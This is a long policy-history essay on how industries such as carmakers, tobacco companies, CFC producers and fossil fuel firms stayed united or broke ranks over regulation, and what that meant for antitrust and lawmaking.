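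Ford had expected this. An internal memorandum from late June recorded that the company was preparing for 1966, but recommended that the 1967 goal "remain our public posture". The industry's claim had some basis, since GM had developed a suitable air pump only that year, in a crash programme of five or six months. Still, four suppliers that had no seats on the association's committees had undone a position agreed by the whole industry.

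### What the government alleged and what it proved

The Justice Department sued the association and the four companies in January 1969. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents from outsiders. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* noted that the government had encouraged carmakers to work together on the problem, and that the department named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators without suing them.

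No court decided whether the allegation was true. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months and returned no indictment. The parties then negotiated a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, and the judge entered it in October 1969. States and cities wanted the companies to admit liability, which would have helped the states and cities claim damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms.

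The closest thing to a judicial account came in a later case, when states and cities asked a federal court to make the companies fit controls to cars already on the road. The judge, Real (1973), wrote in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that the companies had agreed not to release devices or research data to the public unless all of them consented. He thought their conduct had sometimes bordered on sleight of hand and their joint efforts were "less than spectacular". But he held that the patent agreement was not illegal in itself. He only assumed, to decide the legal question, that the companies had also agreed to delay installation. The plaintiffs had conceded that they would not try to prove any specific delay.

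Real dismissed 34 suits because he thought antitrust law existed to protect competition, while smog was a nuisance caused by selling cars. The plaintiffs had claimed much longer delays than the 1963 valve suggests. They argued, for example, that the companies could have fitted a more complete crankcase system to 1961 models but did not do so nationwide until 1968.

Company documents and testimony are quite strong evidence that the carmakers had a common policy on announcements and dates. It is unknown how much sooner drivers would have had cleaner cars without that policy, because a competitive industry with indifferent customers might also have been slow to introduce them.

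### Congress in 1966 and Honda in 1972

The carmakers were still united when they lost the largest safety fight of the decade. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety in car design and began with GM's Chevrolet Corvair. Their association asked Congress to rely on voluntary standards. GM hired private detectives, who questioned Nader's acquaintances about his personal life. The press found out, and in March 1966 GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ribicoff, by then a senator.

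The industry dropped its opposition to mandatory standards that spring. In September President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which had passed both chambers without a vote against it. The Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for every new car, but the companies managed to keep criminal penalties out of it.

This fits the expectation that unity helps an industry less as public attention grows. It does not show that unity attracted the attention, since most of it came from GM's treatment of one critic, Ralph Nader. Road deaths had also risen to about 50,000 a year, which would have put pressure on Congress even if GM had left Nader alone.

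In 1970 Congress set stricter pollution limits. The Clean Air Act amendments required 1975 models to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models. American companies said they could not meet the deadline. Ford, GM, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester applied for a one-year suspension, and when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused, they went to court in *International Harvester Company*, the case Leventhal decided.

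Honda, a Japanese motorcycle company that had only recently begun making cars, had taken no part in the American joint programme. In late 1972 the EPA tested its new engine and found that it met the 1975 standards. A small chamber beside each cylinder burned a fuel-rich mixture, which ignited a much leaner mixture in the cylinder. The fuel burned more completely, so the car did not need a catalytic converter to clean its exhaust. To answer the objection that the system worked only in small cars, Honda later fitted it to a full-sized Chevrolet, which also passed.

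It is harder for companies to hide what is technically possible than to maintain a lobbying coalition. A coalition can carry on after a member leaves, though it loses that member's money and voice. But once one capable company shows that a standard can be met, nobody else can credibly call it impossible. Concealment therefore requires the cooperation of every capable firm, including suppliers and foreign rivals that may have good reason not to take part.

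Even so, Honda's engine did not preserve the 1975 deadline. In February 1973 Leventhal's court told the EPA to reconsider its refusal to postpone it, and two months later the agency granted the extra year, with weaker interim standards. One company's prototype could not show whether Detroit could re-equip its factories for millions of cars in two years. The industry could no longer argue convincingly that the standard was unattainable, but it could still argue about timing. Its cost forecasts also deserve some scepticism, since a later study for the California Air Resources Board found that carmakers typically claim high costs and infeasibility, while the final rules have usually had a modest effect on vehicle costs.

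### The split over California in 2019

Federal law generally forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars. Only California can ask the EPA for a waiver, because it regulated car emissions before the federal government did. Other states may copy California's rules once the EPA grants the waiver. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed to freeze federal fuel-economy and emission standards at their 2020 levels and to end California's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

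In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW, which together sold about 30 percent of new cars in the United States, reached a separate agreement with California. *Gas War* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) reported that they would accept limits slightly looser than the Obama administration's but much stricter than the proposed freeze. The limits tightened by 3.7 percent a year and applied nationwide. In September the Trump administration revoked California's waiver. In October GM, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined the government's side in the lawsuit over the revocation, saying they wanted one national standard.

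By the measures applied to the 1950s, the industry was no longer cohesive. Its trade associations could not hold members to one position or penalise those who left. Volkswagen and Toyota, then the two largest carmakers in the world, chose opposite sides, so size does not explain the split. Each company's circumstances probably mattered more. Volkswagen was trying to repair its reputation in California after cheating on diesel emission tests, while Fiat Chrysler sold mostly trucks and large cars and had been buying credits from other companies to comply with existing rules. All the carmakers wanted predictable rules, but they disagreed over whether the federal government or California was more likely to provide them.

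The administration revoked the waiver despite the split, and in 2020 it replaced the proposed freeze with standards that tightened by 1.5 percent a year. But the split let California secure binding contracts that a united industry would have refused. The four companies and Volvo signed them in August 2020, committing themselves to the stricter limits whatever happened to the waiver.

On 23 November 2020, less than three weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, withdrew the company from the lawsuit and urged others to follow. Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, by then part of Stellantis, did so in February 2021. The companies could see that policy was about to change and wanted to be on good terms with the people who would write the next rules. Their defection did not cause the change. The EPA restored the waiver in 2022.

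California later required that all new cars sold there from 2035 produce no exhaust emissions, with an allowance for some plug-in hybrids. The EPA granted a waiver for this rule in December 2024. This time the industry was largely united, and its main trade association, which included both sides of the 2019 dispute, asked Congress to overturn the waiver. Congress passed a resolution to do so, and President Trump signed it in June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had used a procedure that does not apply to waivers. California cannot enforce the 2035 rule unless a court strikes down the resolution, but the Clean Air Act still lets the state ask for waivers.

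### Antitrust law against both kinds of agreement

In September 2019 news broke that the Justice Department was investigating whether Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW had violated competition law by agreeing together to follow California's terms. The concern had some basis, because when competitors jointly decide what to sell, customers may lose choices they would otherwise have had, even if the purpose is cleaner air. But these companies had made their agreement publicly with a state regulator.

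The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a career official in its antitrust division, told a House committee that June that political appointees had ordered the investigation the day after President Trump attacked the companies on Twitter. Makan Delrahim, who headed the division, denied that politics had played any part.

The 1969 decree had dealt with the opposite kind of agreement. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) summarised it as barring the carmakers from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. This went further than antitrust law normally does, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together, even when they hope to harm a rival. The Justice Department could restrict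 joint statements to regulators because the companies consented.

The court relaxed the restriction in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). The carmakers could again file joint statements, and none had to file its own as well, but they could not agree to withhold individual statements. They still could not agree to delay installing pollution controls. The judgment permitted lawful joint research and was due to expire after five years.

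Prosecutors used antitrust law first against carmakers accused of jointly holding back pollution controls, and later against carmakers that had jointly accepted stricter limits. They did not prove a violation in either case. But an investigation alone can discourage agreements, which is one reason cooperation among AI developers on safety raises antitrust questions. The two groups of carmakers differed in what they had to hide. A secret agreement among competitors is risky whether it weakens or strengthens safety measures, but a company that wants stricter limits can ask a government to impose them on everyone, and then it does not need an agreement with its competitors.

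## Tobacco companies from joint denial to separate deals

In December 1953, the same month that American carmakers formed their joint smog committee, the presidents of five cigarette companies met in New York to decide how to respond to research linking smoking to lung cancer. They agreed to jointly deny the link and did so for more than forty years. In the late 1990s the companies made deals with state governments, starting with the smallest company. In 2009 the largest, Philip Morris, supported a federal law that its main rivals opposed.

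### The agreement of 1953

The best record of the tobacco companies' cooperation comes from a civil racketeering suit that the US government filed in 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler heard nine months of evidence and ruled against the companies in 2006. On appeal, they challenged her legal reasoning but none of her findings of fact, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. The evidence is therefore stronger than that against the carmakers, whose agreements never went to trial.

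The companies at the meeting were Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco. They hired a public relations firm. *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's appeal decision in the racketeering case, quotes the firm's memorandum on what the companies agreed. No company would try to win customers by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than others, whether because of a filter, a longer butt or better tobacco. Each had a reason to accept this, because a company that advertised a safer cigarette might attract a competitor's customers but would also be telling smokers that ordinary cigarettes, including its own, were dangerous.

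On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In it they declared their products harmless and promised to fund independent research, although they had already identified many carcinogens in cigarette smoke. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, head of the public relations firm, had persuaded the chief executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. The companies set up a joint research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, partly to draw attention to sceptics.

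Liggett, the sixth large manufacturer, did not attend the meeting and at first stayed out of the committee, though it eventually joined. Around that time it was advertising its L&M filter cigarette as "just what the doctor ordered", the kind of claim the other five had agreed to give up.

The companies also paid more than $600 million over the years to the Tobacco Institute, which spoke for them publicly. Their chief executives sat on its executive committee, which had final approval of its statements and warned internally that any company acting out of self-interest, particularly in advertising, would leave the industry vulnerable. The companies' lawyers also worked together. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, describes a Committee of Counsel, joint preparation of witnesses and special accounts that paid for research directed by lawyers. In a 1972 memorandum, which SourceWatch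 reproduces from the court's findings, a Tobacco Institute official called the industry's approach a "holding strategy" that meant "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

Few industries have been this cohesive, but the companies still competed for worried smokers. They promoted low-tar brands as less harmful without ever conceding that their other cigarettes caused disease, even though they knew smokers made up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. The government also alleged that the companies had deliberately held back safer designs, but Kessler found that it had not proved this.

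### Why no company broke ranks

Fear of lawsuits held the companies together more firmly than a trade association could have. American smokers began suing in 1954, and for over forty years the industry boasted that it had never lost a case, as *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* recounts. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 against Liggett, but an appeal court overturned it.

The companies argued that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer, and that smokers had in any case chosen to smoke. An admission by one company would have weakened both arguments for all of them. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a Tobacco Institute memorandum that called the claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because a company cannot easily argue that an addicted customer chose freely.

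The company that made the admission would also have suffered first, since its former customers could have cited the admission in court. The threat of such lawsuits worked like one of Olson's selective incentives, except that plaintiffs' lawyers would have punished a disloyal company without any prompting from its competitors.

### Four decades with little regulation

In 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission then adopted a rule that packages and advertisements must warn of death from cancer and other diseases. Congress overrode the rule in 1965 with a law that required only a mild warning, and only on packages.

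Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argue in *Compromise or Capitulation?* that the companies gained more than they lost from the 1965 law. It barred states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising, and the warning it required helped the companies argue in court that smokers had known the risk. The paper makes a similar argument about the 1970 deal that took cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Until then, broadcasters that carried the advertisements also had to carry free anti-smoking messages, which had affected viewers more than the advertisements did. After the deal, the companies moved their marketing elsewhere and the free messages stopped.

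The industry did lose some fights. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and extended the ban to longer ones the next year, despite fierce opposition from the companies. But no federal agency regulated cigarettes as a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to in 1996 by issuing rules to limit marketing to young people. The companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never given the agency that power.

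Some of the industry's advantages did not depend on cohesion. About two in five American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, governments earned money from tobacco taxes, and politicians from tobacco-growing states held senior positions in Congress. Cohesion probably mattered most in court, where plaintiffs could have used one company's admissions and documents against the others.

### Liggett settles

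In 1994 Mississippi sued the cigarette companies to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and other states followed. The companies' argument that smokers had freely chosen to smoke was much weaker against the states, which had borne the costs without making that choice.

Liggett was in a worse position than its competitors because a single large judgment could have bankrupted it. Its market share was small, at 2.4 percent when Kessler ruled, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, was also trying to win control of the company that owned Reynolds, and hoped a settlement would make a merger with Liggett more attractive. Liggett settled with five states in March 1996 and with many more a year later.

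As part of these deals, Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, handed over internal documents and helped the states against the other companies. The settlements cost it fairly little, because it had mostly promised a share of its profits and it had hardly any. Lawsuits, which had once given every company a reason to stay united, now gave the weakest one a reason to settle separately. Kessler later held that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy and imposed no penalties on it.

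Liggett's defection was only one reason the companies' common front collapsed. Minnesota, which had also sued in 1994, forced the companies to produce millions of pages of internal documents, most of which its lawyers would have obtained without Liggett's help. In June 1997 the larger companies negotiated a national settlement under which they would have accepted FDA regulation in return for protection from many lawsuits. That October Philip Morris conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions" and promised not to debate the matter outside court.

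The national settlement needed an act of Congress. When senators wrote a much tougher bill without the legal protection, the companies campaigned against it together, even though Liggett had left two years earlier. The bill failed in June 1998.

### How the 1998 settlement protected the companies that signed it

In November 1998 Philip Morris, Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four states had already settled separately. The states dropped their claims, and the companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, with payments continuing indefinitely after that. The companies also had to put their internal documents on the internet and accept limits on marketing, especially to young people, but the agreement did not regulate what was in a cigarette. It required them to close the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco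 Research, which ended much of the organized cooperation that had kept them united.

The payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, which makes them work much like a tax. The companies could recover the money by raising prices, provided that nobody undercut them. A manufacturer that had not signed would owe nothing and could sell more cheaply, so the agreement dealt with such manufacturers in three ways:

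- States passed laws that made them deposit a similar amount per cigarette in an escrow account, from which a state could collect if it later won a lawsuit against them.
- If the signatories lost too much of the market to outsiders, they could reduce their payments to any state that had not enforced its escrow law diligently.
- Small manufacturers that joined early, including Liggett, paid nothing on sales up to roughly their previous market share. This gave existing small companies a reason to sign but was no help to a new one.

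State governments therefore had a financial interest in protecting the largest cigarette companies from cheap competition. The companies had lost their joint organizations, but their voluntary 1953 agreement had never given them power over newcomers.

### Why Philip Morris wanted the FDA

Philip Morris began planning for regulation while the industry was still fighting the FDA in court. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched the documents released under the settlement and concluded that the company wanted to repair its image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. In the company's own market research, 63 percent of the public expected FDA regulation to make people think cigarettes could be safe, according to McDaniel and Malone's university (UCSF, 2005).

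The company also hoped to reduce its legal risk. In a 1998 white paper, its lawyers wrote that under "reasonable" FDA authority, adults would accept the inherent risks of smoking and the government would keep them informed about those risks. Glantz and his colleagues interpreted this as a plan to shift responsibility from the company to the government.

Philip Morris's market position gave it another reason to support the bill. It sold about half of all American cigarettes, most of them Marlboros, and rules that make it harder to start or promote a brand favour the company that already has the most popular one. Macedoni and Weinberger recall that critics therefore called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They attribute the split to fixed compliance costs, which could ruin a rival that made a discount brand such as Bronco or Roger.

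This explanation fits Reynolds and Lorillard less well, because both could afford the lawyers and laboratories even though they were much smaller than Philip Morris. They probably had more to fear from the barriers to new products and from the limits on advertising, which made it harder to win over Marlboro smokers. Lorillard also depended on a menthol brand, Newport, and the law left the FDA free to ban menthol later.

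### What the 2009 law did

President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009. It gave the FDA power to set standards for tobacco products, required large picture warnings and restored the right of states and cities to restrict cigarette advertising. It also banned most flavours, but not menthol.

Cigarettes already on sale on 15 February 2007 could stay on the market without the FDA's approval. A company introducing a different one had to apply, usually by showing that it was substantially equivalent to a product from before that date. Products launched in the law's first 21 months could stay on sale while the FDA considered their applications. The FDA did not clear any product as substantially equivalent until 2013, when it cleared two Lorillard cigarettes. The agency extended the rules to electronic cigarettes in 2016 but kept the 2007 date. Most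 of those products did not exist then, so almost every manufacturer needed permission.

Other provisions protect existing companies. The FDA may not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, and before setting a standard, it must consider whether the standard is technically achievable and whether it would create a black market. States may not set their own product standards, except for fire safety. Tobacco manufacturers and growers have three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

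### Did the split make the law possible?

The sequence of bills suggests that the industry's split was not enough to get FDA regulation passed. In 2004, Philip Morris and the main health groups both supported identical bills in the House and Senate (Givel 2005), but the House rejected FDA regulation. It passed a similar bill in 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress, but the Bush administration threatened a veto. The bill became law only after the 2008 election, with its basic terms hardly changed.

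Philip Morris's support still mattered because it deprived the opposition of its richest member and let legislators who were reluctant to regulate business point out that the biggest company in the market wanted the bill. The companies had defeated the 1998 bill by campaigning together, although they also had more reason to fight that one because it would have cost them far more money.

The company did not get everything it wanted. The chairman of its parent company, Altria, objected to some of the marketing limits on free-speech grounds, and the FDA can still order nicotine reduced almost to zero. But Philip Morris and the health groups had negotiated the bill when a Republican government looked likely to last, and Glantz and his co-authors argue that the health groups could have demanded a stronger law after the 2008 election. Glantz is a long-standing opponent of the industry and Eubanks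 had led the government's racketeering case, so they are not neutral, and nobody knows whether Congress would have passed a tougher bill. They have a stronger case that Philip Morris helped to make regulation possible several years before it passed and, in return, influenced its content.

The health groups were divided too. Some opposed the bill because Philip Morris supported it. *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing*, from the anti-industry site PR Watch, claims that the company had planned since 1996 to split its critics. Glantz and his co-authors credit the aeroplane smoking ban to a public health movement that stayed united.

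Cigarette companies kept resisting after the law passed, and they did not need a common front to do so. Defeating a bill in Congress usually takes a coalition, but a single company can challenge a rule in court, and the whole industry may benefit if it wins. After the FDA chose nine picture warnings in 2011, the companies sued, and a court struck the warnings down in 2012. The agency did not issue new ones until 2020. Further lawsuits had kept those off packages as of December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

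## Makers of ozone-depleting chemicals and the fossil fuel lobby

Like Philip Morris, the American chemical company DuPont was the largest in its industry when it came out in favour of regulation. In 1986 it accepted international limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and in 1992 governments agreed to end most CFC production in rich countries by 1996. Large oil companies broke with their industry over climate change from the late 1990s onwards, but the US Congress never passed a general limit on carbon dioxide.

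### The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy

CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and did not burn, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foams, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the University of California chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont replied that nobody had proved this, but promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health. At the time, DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

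In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer-goods companies followed before the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Most European governments imposed no such ban, so companies such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for sprays, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

In 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict the remaining uses of CFCs. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which united producers and their customers. The proposal failed. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, says American industry blocked it, while Maxwell and Briscoe think the lobby was hardly needed. The public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and by 1983 the National Academy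 of Sciences had cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. With so much else in the industry's favour, the outcome is weak evidence for the effect of cohesion.

### DuPont accepts limits

In 1985 British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a severe thinning that came back each spring and that no model had predicted. By the following June, CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. That month two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence. They found that continued growth would damage the ozone layer under almost every assumption they tried. DuPont's senior managers agreed that the world should cap production.

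DuPont set out its new position in a statement circulated on 26 September 1986. The company still saw no immediate danger, but it said that scientists could not determine what rate of growth was safe, so it would be "prudent" to limit emissions worldwide through a United Nations protocol. It added that alternatives could reach the market in roughly five years if there were an incentive to make them.

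Falkner (2005) writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front. In Maxwell and Briscoe's account, however, DuPont worked through the Alliance to win over the companies that used CFCs, and waited until the Alliance had announced a change of policy before announcing its own. If so, DuPont moved the whole American coalition to a new position rather than defecting from it. Falkner's description fits the international industry better, because the European producers suspected DuPont of having made a technical breakthrough and wanting to profit from it. They grudgingly accepted only a limit that left room for some growth.

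In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont had asked only for a cap on growth, and its representatives told Congress that year that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

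### Why DuPont changed its mind

A common explanation is that DuPont stood to make more money from substitutes than from CFCs. CFCs were a bulk commodity with too many factories, and in the early 1980s DuPont's after-tax profit on them was about 3 percent of sales. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times as much, and that only a few large companies had the engineering skill to make them. For example, if DuPont sold 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1,000 a tonne and kept 3 percent, it would make $3,000. If it instead sold 50 tonnes of a substitute at $5,000 a tonne and kept 10 percent, it would make $25,000. But no customer would pay $5,000 while ICI still offered CFCs for $1,000, so DuPont needed a rule that bound every producer.

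This explanation is incomplete, because DuPont already knew by 1981 which substitutes might work and what they would cost, yet it opposed the EPA's rule and stopped researching them. Something else must have changed by 1986.

Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that advances in alternatives smoothed the way for the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Dugoua tested this idea by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 CFC substitutes, and comparing them with those on other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. There were few patents or articles on the substitutes before 1987. After the treaty, patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by 500 percent relative to the comparison group. A different statistical method gave smaller increases, of 135 and 180 percent. The rise was also gradual,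 whereas patents should have jumped at once and then fallen back if companies had been hiding finished inventions until a treaty made them valuable.

This is good evidence that DuPont had no product ready to sell, but it doesn't show that the company expected to lose money. Chemists had known the substitute molecules for decades, and what remained was to test whether they were toxic, build plants and redesign equipment. Even before it had anything new to patent, a company with DuPont's laboratories could be fairly confident of doing that work better than its rivals.

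DuPont said it followed the science. The ozone hole mattered, but in 1986 scientists were still arguing over whether industrial chlorine or a natural process had caused it. Aircraft measurements linked the hole to chlorine only around the time that governments signed the treaty. The science therefore explains the renewed attention to ozone in 1985, and the concern among DuPont's own modellers, better than it explains why managers, after twelve years of uncertainty, now saw that uncertainty as a reason to act.

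The threat of American rules fits the timing of the industry's shift best. An environmental group had sued the EPA in 1984 to force a decision, and by 1986 agency officials were saying that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont remembered what had happened when the United States banned aerosols by itself, and it supported the treaty only once American officials assured it that no provision would favor European producers.

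There is much less evidence that DuPont feared lawsuits. Someone with skin cancer would have struggled to prove that CFCs had caused it, let alone which company's CFCs were responsible. Any such risk would also have been greater in 1988 than in 1986, since the evidence against CFCs had grown stronger.

The European producers' interests explain the treaty's terms better than they explain DuPont's decision. These producers had kept their aerosol customers and did not face the EPA, so they had less reason than DuPont to support limits, and the 50 percent cut was a compromise between their governments and the Americans. DuPont most likely acted when it did because of the prospect of American rules, and was willing to accept a limit on all producers because it hoped to sell substitutes.

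### From a limit to a phase-out

In early 1988 a group of senators asked DuPont to keep its old promise and stop making CFCs. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not point to the need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists, whose only member from industry was McFarland, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

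DuPont's claim to have followed the science is much stronger here, since it reversed its position within weeks and the report was the only large change in that time. Falkner objects that the report was not conclusive and did not call for any particular policy. Most companies that used CFCs kept defending the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise. He thinks DuPont saw that stricter regulation was coming and wanted an orderly phase-out that it could help design. The two accounts are compatible, because a company already committed to substitutes had less to lose by believing bad news about CFCs.

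This time DuPont acted alone. Its customers, political allies for years, now worried about who would supply the coolant for equipment they already owned. The other producers mostly followed. Thirteen of them were already sharing the cost of safety tests on substitutes. Hoechst, the largest German producer, accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and four months later set itself a deadline of 1995. Germany then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

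Regulation was not quite as profitable as DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for a new chemical from DuPont. The producers then united again to defend hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that still damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. DuPont, which had supported regulating CFCs, lobbied alongside Atochem to keep HCFCs in use. With support from makers of refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, the two companies won permission in 1992 for some uses to continue until 2030.

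### The Global Climate Coalition

The fossil fuel industry and its large customers organised early, forming the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose mandatory limits on greenhouse gases. Its founders were oil, coal, electricity, car and chemical companies and their trade associations. The coalition had money, a common position and a seat at the international negotiations, but no way to punish a company for leaving. It argued publicly that the science was too uncertain to justify limits, although its technical advisers wrote in 1995 that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established.

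BP was the first large oil company to leave the Global Climate Coalition. It left around May 1997, when its chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford that companies should take precautions against climate change. DuPont also left, followed by Shell in 1998, Ford in 1999, and DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors in early 2000. The coalition then stopped admitting individual companies and became a group of trade associations, so some of the companies that had left were still funding it indirectly. It closed in 2002.

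The coalition had lost its unity, but it had won by the time it closed. In July 1997, two months after Browne's speech, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that spared developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, set limits only for industrial countries, and President Clinton never sent it to the Senate. President Bush rejected it in March 2001. That June, a State Department official prepared to tell the coalition that Bush had done so partly because of its advice, though officials tend to give visitors this kind of credit. Trade unions and farm groups had also opposed Kyoto, and such a united Senate probably didn't need much persuading by any one lobby.

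BP's departure therefore changed BP's reputation, and perhaps the coalition's, but did not change American policy. Exxon and the coal and railway associations stayed in the coalition.

### The emissions trading bill of 2009

A more serious split came in January 2007, when ten companies and four environmental groups formed the US Climate Action Partnership. Its members included DuPont, BP's American arm, General Electric and several electricity companies. They asked Congress for cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. In April the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. Companies now had reason to expect rules from the EPA and might do better by helping to write a law. DuPont had been in a similar position in 1986.

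Their support helped to shape the bill, which would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. At first it would have given away most of the permits, many of them to electricity companies, which were to pass the value on to their customers. The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with 44 Democrats against.

The rest of business did not follow. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, helped organise rallies against the bill, and the US Chamber of Commerce kept opposing it after several electricity companies resigned from the Chamber in protest. BP, ConocoPhillips and the machinery maker Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010. In July, Senate leaders abandoned the bill without a vote.

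A united industry might have stopped the bill in the House, so the split may have helped it pass there. The split wasn't enough to get the bill through the Senate, where a minority can require 60 votes. Democrats from coal and manufacturing states also had doubts, and with unemployment close to 10 percent, any bill that raised energy prices was hard to sell. The companies that opposed the bill needed only 41 senators to block it, while the partnership needed 60 as well as a majority in the House.

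### When oil companies break ranks

After the bill failed, President Obama turned to EPA regulation. One of his targets was methane, a strong greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. *Breaking ranks* (Drahos, 2025) describes the industry's response and gives an unusually close view of how companies decide whether to leave a common position.

Drahos separates what a company wants from what it says. A company may sincerely support or oppose a rule. It may also pretend to support a rule it dislikes, or go along with opposition to a rule it would welcome. Three things decide which:

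- **What the rule would cost the company**, compared with its competitors. This includes the danger that any sign of support will bring on stricter rules later.
- **Pressure from people whose opinion matters to it**, such as investors, campaigners, politicians and other companies in the industry. A company may even want a rule that costs it money, if the worst performers are damaging the whole industry's reputation.
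- **How likely the rule is anyway.** When it looks inevitable, a company gains influence over the details by supporting it.

On this theory, an industry is most likely to split when some members can comply cheaply and are under strong outside pressure. It stays united against a rule that is expensive for everyone and can still be stopped. It may unite in support of a rule that nobody expects to stop.

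The methane rules are a good test of the theory because three successive administrations dealt with much the same policy. Obama's EPA issued it in 2016, Trump's removed it in 2020, and Congress restored it under Biden in 2021. Drahos carried out 71 confidential interviews between 2022 and 2024, 28 of them with people from oil and gas companies or their trade associations. He also read submissions to the EPA and thousands of pages of internal documents from the API, ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP and Shell that a congressional inquiry had released.

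Under Obama, the trade associations and more than thirty companies publicly opposed the rules or asked for weaker ones, and no company publicly supported them. A few companies wanted federal regulation but said so only in private, to regulators or colleagues. Most were genuinely opposed, because rules for new wells would require the EPA to regulate the far larger number of old ones.

Under Trump, 12 companies publicly supported keeping federal regulation, including ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips. Leaks had become cheaper to find and repair, and large companies had already begun doing so. A 2018 study found that methane emissions were about 60 percent higher than the EPA's estimate, which weakened the industry's case that gas was a clean alternative to coal. Investors were also pressing harder. In 2015 a group of 37 investors with $100 billion in assets had asked companies to support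 regulation, and by August 2019 the group had grown to 140 with more than $5.5 trillion. Smaller companies faced higher costs and less of this pressure, and nearly all the trade associations backed Trump.

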